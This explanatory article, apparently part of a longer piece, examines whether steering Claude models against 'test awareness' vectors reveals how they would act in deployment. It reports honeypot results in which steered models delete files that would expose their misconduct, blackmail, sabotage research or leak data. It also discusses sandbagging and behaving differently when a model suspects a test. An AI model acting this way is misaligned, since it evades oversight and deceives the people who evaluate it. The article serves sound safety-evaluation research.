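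The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one about an AI having a conversation. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the output incoherent, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled.

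Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also led to misconduct, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests less and never led to misconduct. Without edits, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

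In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that a scan may expose its misconduct, but that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unedited model refused to delete them. When the researchers steered against the testing vector, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unedited model's response had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic suggests that it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

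The effect of steering varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unedited model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved, while the steered model misbehaved in one to a few cases (a few percent). On scenarios about financial crime, the unedited model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misconduct. An earlier version from the same training run was more sensitive to steering, and some vectors made it misbehave more often on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the improvement during training came partly from recognising tests and partly from better behaviour that did not depend on recognising them.

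### Later models and their controls

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, mostly using automated audits, in which one AI model simulates users and tools while another scores the responses. In these experiments, control vectors also affected behaviour:

| Model | Steering against test awareness | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (honeypots) | Misconduct rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | No misconduct |
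| Claude Opus 4.5 (audits) | Modest rise | Similar but weaker effect |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (audits) | Moderate rise with one of four vectors | Much smaller effect |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (audits) | Moderate rise with all three vectors | Smaller rise |

The Opus 4.5 card reports that the steered model showed more of the mildly concerning behaviour it also shows without edits, but no new kinds of extreme misconduct. Anthropic attributes part of this increase to steering itself, which moves activations out of their usual distribution. In a separate test, blackmail rose slightly with some of the test-awareness vectors but not with random ones. On tests of deception and flattery, however, some test-awareness vectors improved the model's behaviour, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much as the test-awareness vectors did.

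For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its controls from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls match the test-awareness vectors more closely than random features do, because those vectors also came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes all stayed near zero, even when the model mentioned tests much less often.

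The results for Opus 4.8 are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that steering along every direction tried, including the controls, made the output worse, and that this "confounds the interpretation of our results to some degree". One control vector reduced mentions of tests about as much as the test-awareness vectors did. Another control vector damaged the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of its comparison of output quality.

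### How much a control comparison can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 8 of 100 runs with a chosen vector and in 5 of 100 with random vectors of equal size. The difference is 3 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about −4 to +10 points, so the experiment establishes little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points, the researchers would need about 1,050 runs in each condition. Comparing the two edits on the same prompts could reduce that number.

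A single control vector can also mislead. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a vector meant to represent grading by a machine instead of a person. In a scenario about leaking information, the leaking rate was 0.72 with the vector subtracted and 0.88 with it added. Subtracting and adding one random vector of the same length gave rates of 0.78 and 0.62, a difference of the same size in the opposite direction.

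Sonnet 4.5's honeypot result is much clearer than the invented example. The strongest of the 14 vectors Anthropic tried led to misconduct in 8 or 9 of 100 scenarios, while ten random features led to none in up to 1,000 runs. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this difference, even though 8–9% was the highest rate among the vectors.

The ten features are still a small sample of possible directions. If one feature in four could cause some misconduct, a random choice of ten would miss all such features about 6% of the time. The controls also matched only the chosen features in length. The four vectors from contrasting prompts had various lengths, so the controls are weaker evidence about those vectors.

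### Does the edit reveal conduct or cause it?

The rise may show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, takes this view when it calls Sonnet 4.5's 8% rate "more realistic" than zero. The edit may instead damage the model's judgement or trigger conduct that no user would encounter, in which case the 8% rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

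An experiment with a known answer supports the more worrying interpretation. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment, using documents that described it as writing type hints (optional notes in Python code) only during tests. Steering against test awareness made the model act as if it were deployed, so the method can reveal a difference that training has put there. However, a model damaged by the steering might also leave out type hints, so controls matter here too.

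Evidence from unedited runs is especially useful because no edit could have caused the behaviour. Anthropic collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four features related to test awareness predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Their activity on the prompt alone was an even weaker predictor. These features may therefore play a small part in ordinary behaviour, but the correlation doesn't prove it, since a blatant scenario could both look fake and make a model more careful.

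Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition by exaggerating the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, the method calculates

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

The amplified model takes Sonnet 4.5's logits and adds α times their difference from Sonnet 4's, so α = 0 gives Sonnet 4.5 and α = −1 gives Sonnet 4. If a word's logit rose from 1 in Sonnet 4 to 3 in Sonnet 4.5, α = 1 raises it to 5. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already leaned towards treating those scenarios as tests, though neither model would normally write the amplified text.

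Other details suggest that the edit damaged the model. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually discuss the action first, but the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without doing so. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

In the scenarios where Opus 4.8's misconduct rose most, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. In earlier models, the rise had come mainly from complying with requests they would normally refuse. Anthropic tentatively concludes that test awareness makes Opus 4.8 somewhat more honest and thorough. But the edit could also have produced this pattern by disrupting the link between the model's reasoning and its answers, and the loss of output quality makes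 that explanation harder to dismiss.

### What else the vector may remove

An edit can work through the model's normal mechanism and still mislead auditors about how the model behaves in deployment. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test. If a real user sends a forged document to get help with fraud, a model that suspects the document is fake may refuse. Steering against that suspicion would remove this defence, so the edited model would misbehave more often with that user than the unedited model would.

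A vector could also combine test awareness with something closer to ethical behaviour. Anthropic raised this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 but considered it less likely, because its contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to represent ethics. Still, the model may have learned to associate tests with good behaviour, so recognising a test could lead it to follow its principles without any strategy to deceive the testers.

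Steering can also leave some test awareness in place. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words, to look for unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6 on the blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated mentions of a test, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how the model would act with no awareness of being tested.

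However, this measure may exaggerate unspoken awareness. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one token mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of responses would count as aware even if none were.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, comments that it should not be difficult to test whether the model uses test awareness to recognise misuse. One way would be to measure the vector's activity during real misuse attempts. If it is active there and steering against it makes the model comply, the vector contributes to a defence that real users encounter. If it is active only in artificial scenarios, suppressing it is a better guide to deployment.

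The best evidence that steering predicts behaviour in deployment would be an unedited model that misbehaves at a similar rate, in a similar way and with similar reasoning, in scenarios it does not recognise as tests. Liu and Chen's clamping test would add to this evidence if the steered model still misbehaved when its later neurons were kept within their normal ranges. Damage from the edit would be the better explanation if misconduct rose together with errors on unrelated tasks, or if other vectors that reduced output quality as much had the same effect.

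More realistic audits would make the unedited comparison easier. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared simulated coding sessions with its employees' real ones. Audits based on real sessions produced less activity along the test-awareness vectors than other audits, but still more than the real sessions. About 30% of these audits scored at or below the typical real session, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both kinds of session produced the same activity.

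Measuring how often a model recognises tests does not show how recognising them affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for test awareness on 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means that an AI judge connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Awareness could make a model more careful, or less careful if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

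The measurement may also miss cases of evaluation awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and draws some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

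### When steering finds no hidden ability

Auditors also use steering to look for sandbagging. Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against test awareness and refusal while the models answered questions about practical biology. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the company found no evidence that the models were hiding knowledge.

If an edit reveals no hidden ability, how reassuring that is depends on whether the edit would have worked on a model that was sandbagging. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), steering with sparse-autoencoder features had moderate success in recovering hidden performance, but steering with directions from simple classifiers had very little effect on sandbagging. Experiments on models with known hidden abilities also found that a direction that unlocks an ability hidden in one way can fail when the ability is hidden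 in another. Before relying on a negative result, auditors could try the same edit on a version of the model they have trained to underperform.

### Why access matters

How much a failure under steering matters depends on who can edit the model. Users of a closed model can usually only send it text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its activations or retrain it, and so can someone who steals a closed model's weights.

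Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare a simple prompt-side test with steering on seven open models. Six of the models had high failure rates under both methods, at 77% to nearly 100% for the prompt-side test and 98% to 100% for steering. The seventh, a Llama model given extra training to harden it, failed 0% of the time under the prompt-side test and 91% under steering.

Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately because neither alone describes the hardened model's safety. The 91% does not show that users can get harmful answers when a company offers the model only through a chat window, and the 0% gives little assurance when a company releases the weights.

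The 0% comes from 572 requests, so the true failure rate on similar requests under this test is probably below about 0.5%, but a different prompt might still succeed. Mishra and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only exact matches between internal states. They also scored the answers by searching for set phrases, which can't show whether a harmful answer would be useful to anyone.

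Che and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), treat the results of prompt testing as a lower bound, since a better prompt may always reveal more. They propose tests that change the activations or weights, which Mishra and colleagues describe as exposing failures more reliably. Such tests are a useful guide to worst-case behaviour. If a model resists strong tampering, testers have some reassurance that they haven't overlooked an easy prompt, though only a wide range of tests can make it convincing. If tampering produces the behaviour being tested for, people with access to the weights can produce it too, but the developer still has to find out whether a prompt can.

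Auditors need to test fine-tuning separately, because a model whose behavior withstands activation edits may still change quickly with training. Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst-case misuse of open-weight models by deliberately training them in high-risk subjects and testing the results. An attacker could use an ability whether the training revealed it or taught it, so the distinction matters less for this estimate than for finding out whether the original model was sandbagging.

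An audit therefore needs to specify which claim it tests. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment directly supports only the last claim in this table, and the unedited runs are weak evidence that the same features also matter in normal use.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs in ordinary use | Unedited responses to real or realistic tasks, with the number of failures and the sample size | Every deployment, especially where the model acts without human review |
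| Some prompt can elicit it | One prompt that works on the unedited model; to argue that none exists, a strong search that reliably finds known triggers | Any service that accepts text from users or outside sources, including closed models |
| Modest fine-tuning would bring it out | Training with a stated number of examples, then testing on new tasks; a comparison model without the ability if the claim is that training revealed it | Open-weight models, services that let customers fine-tune, and stolen weights |
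| Edits to internals can produce it | A larger effect than several control edits of equal size, with output quality reported for each | Open-weight models, stolen weights, and products whose operators steer the model |
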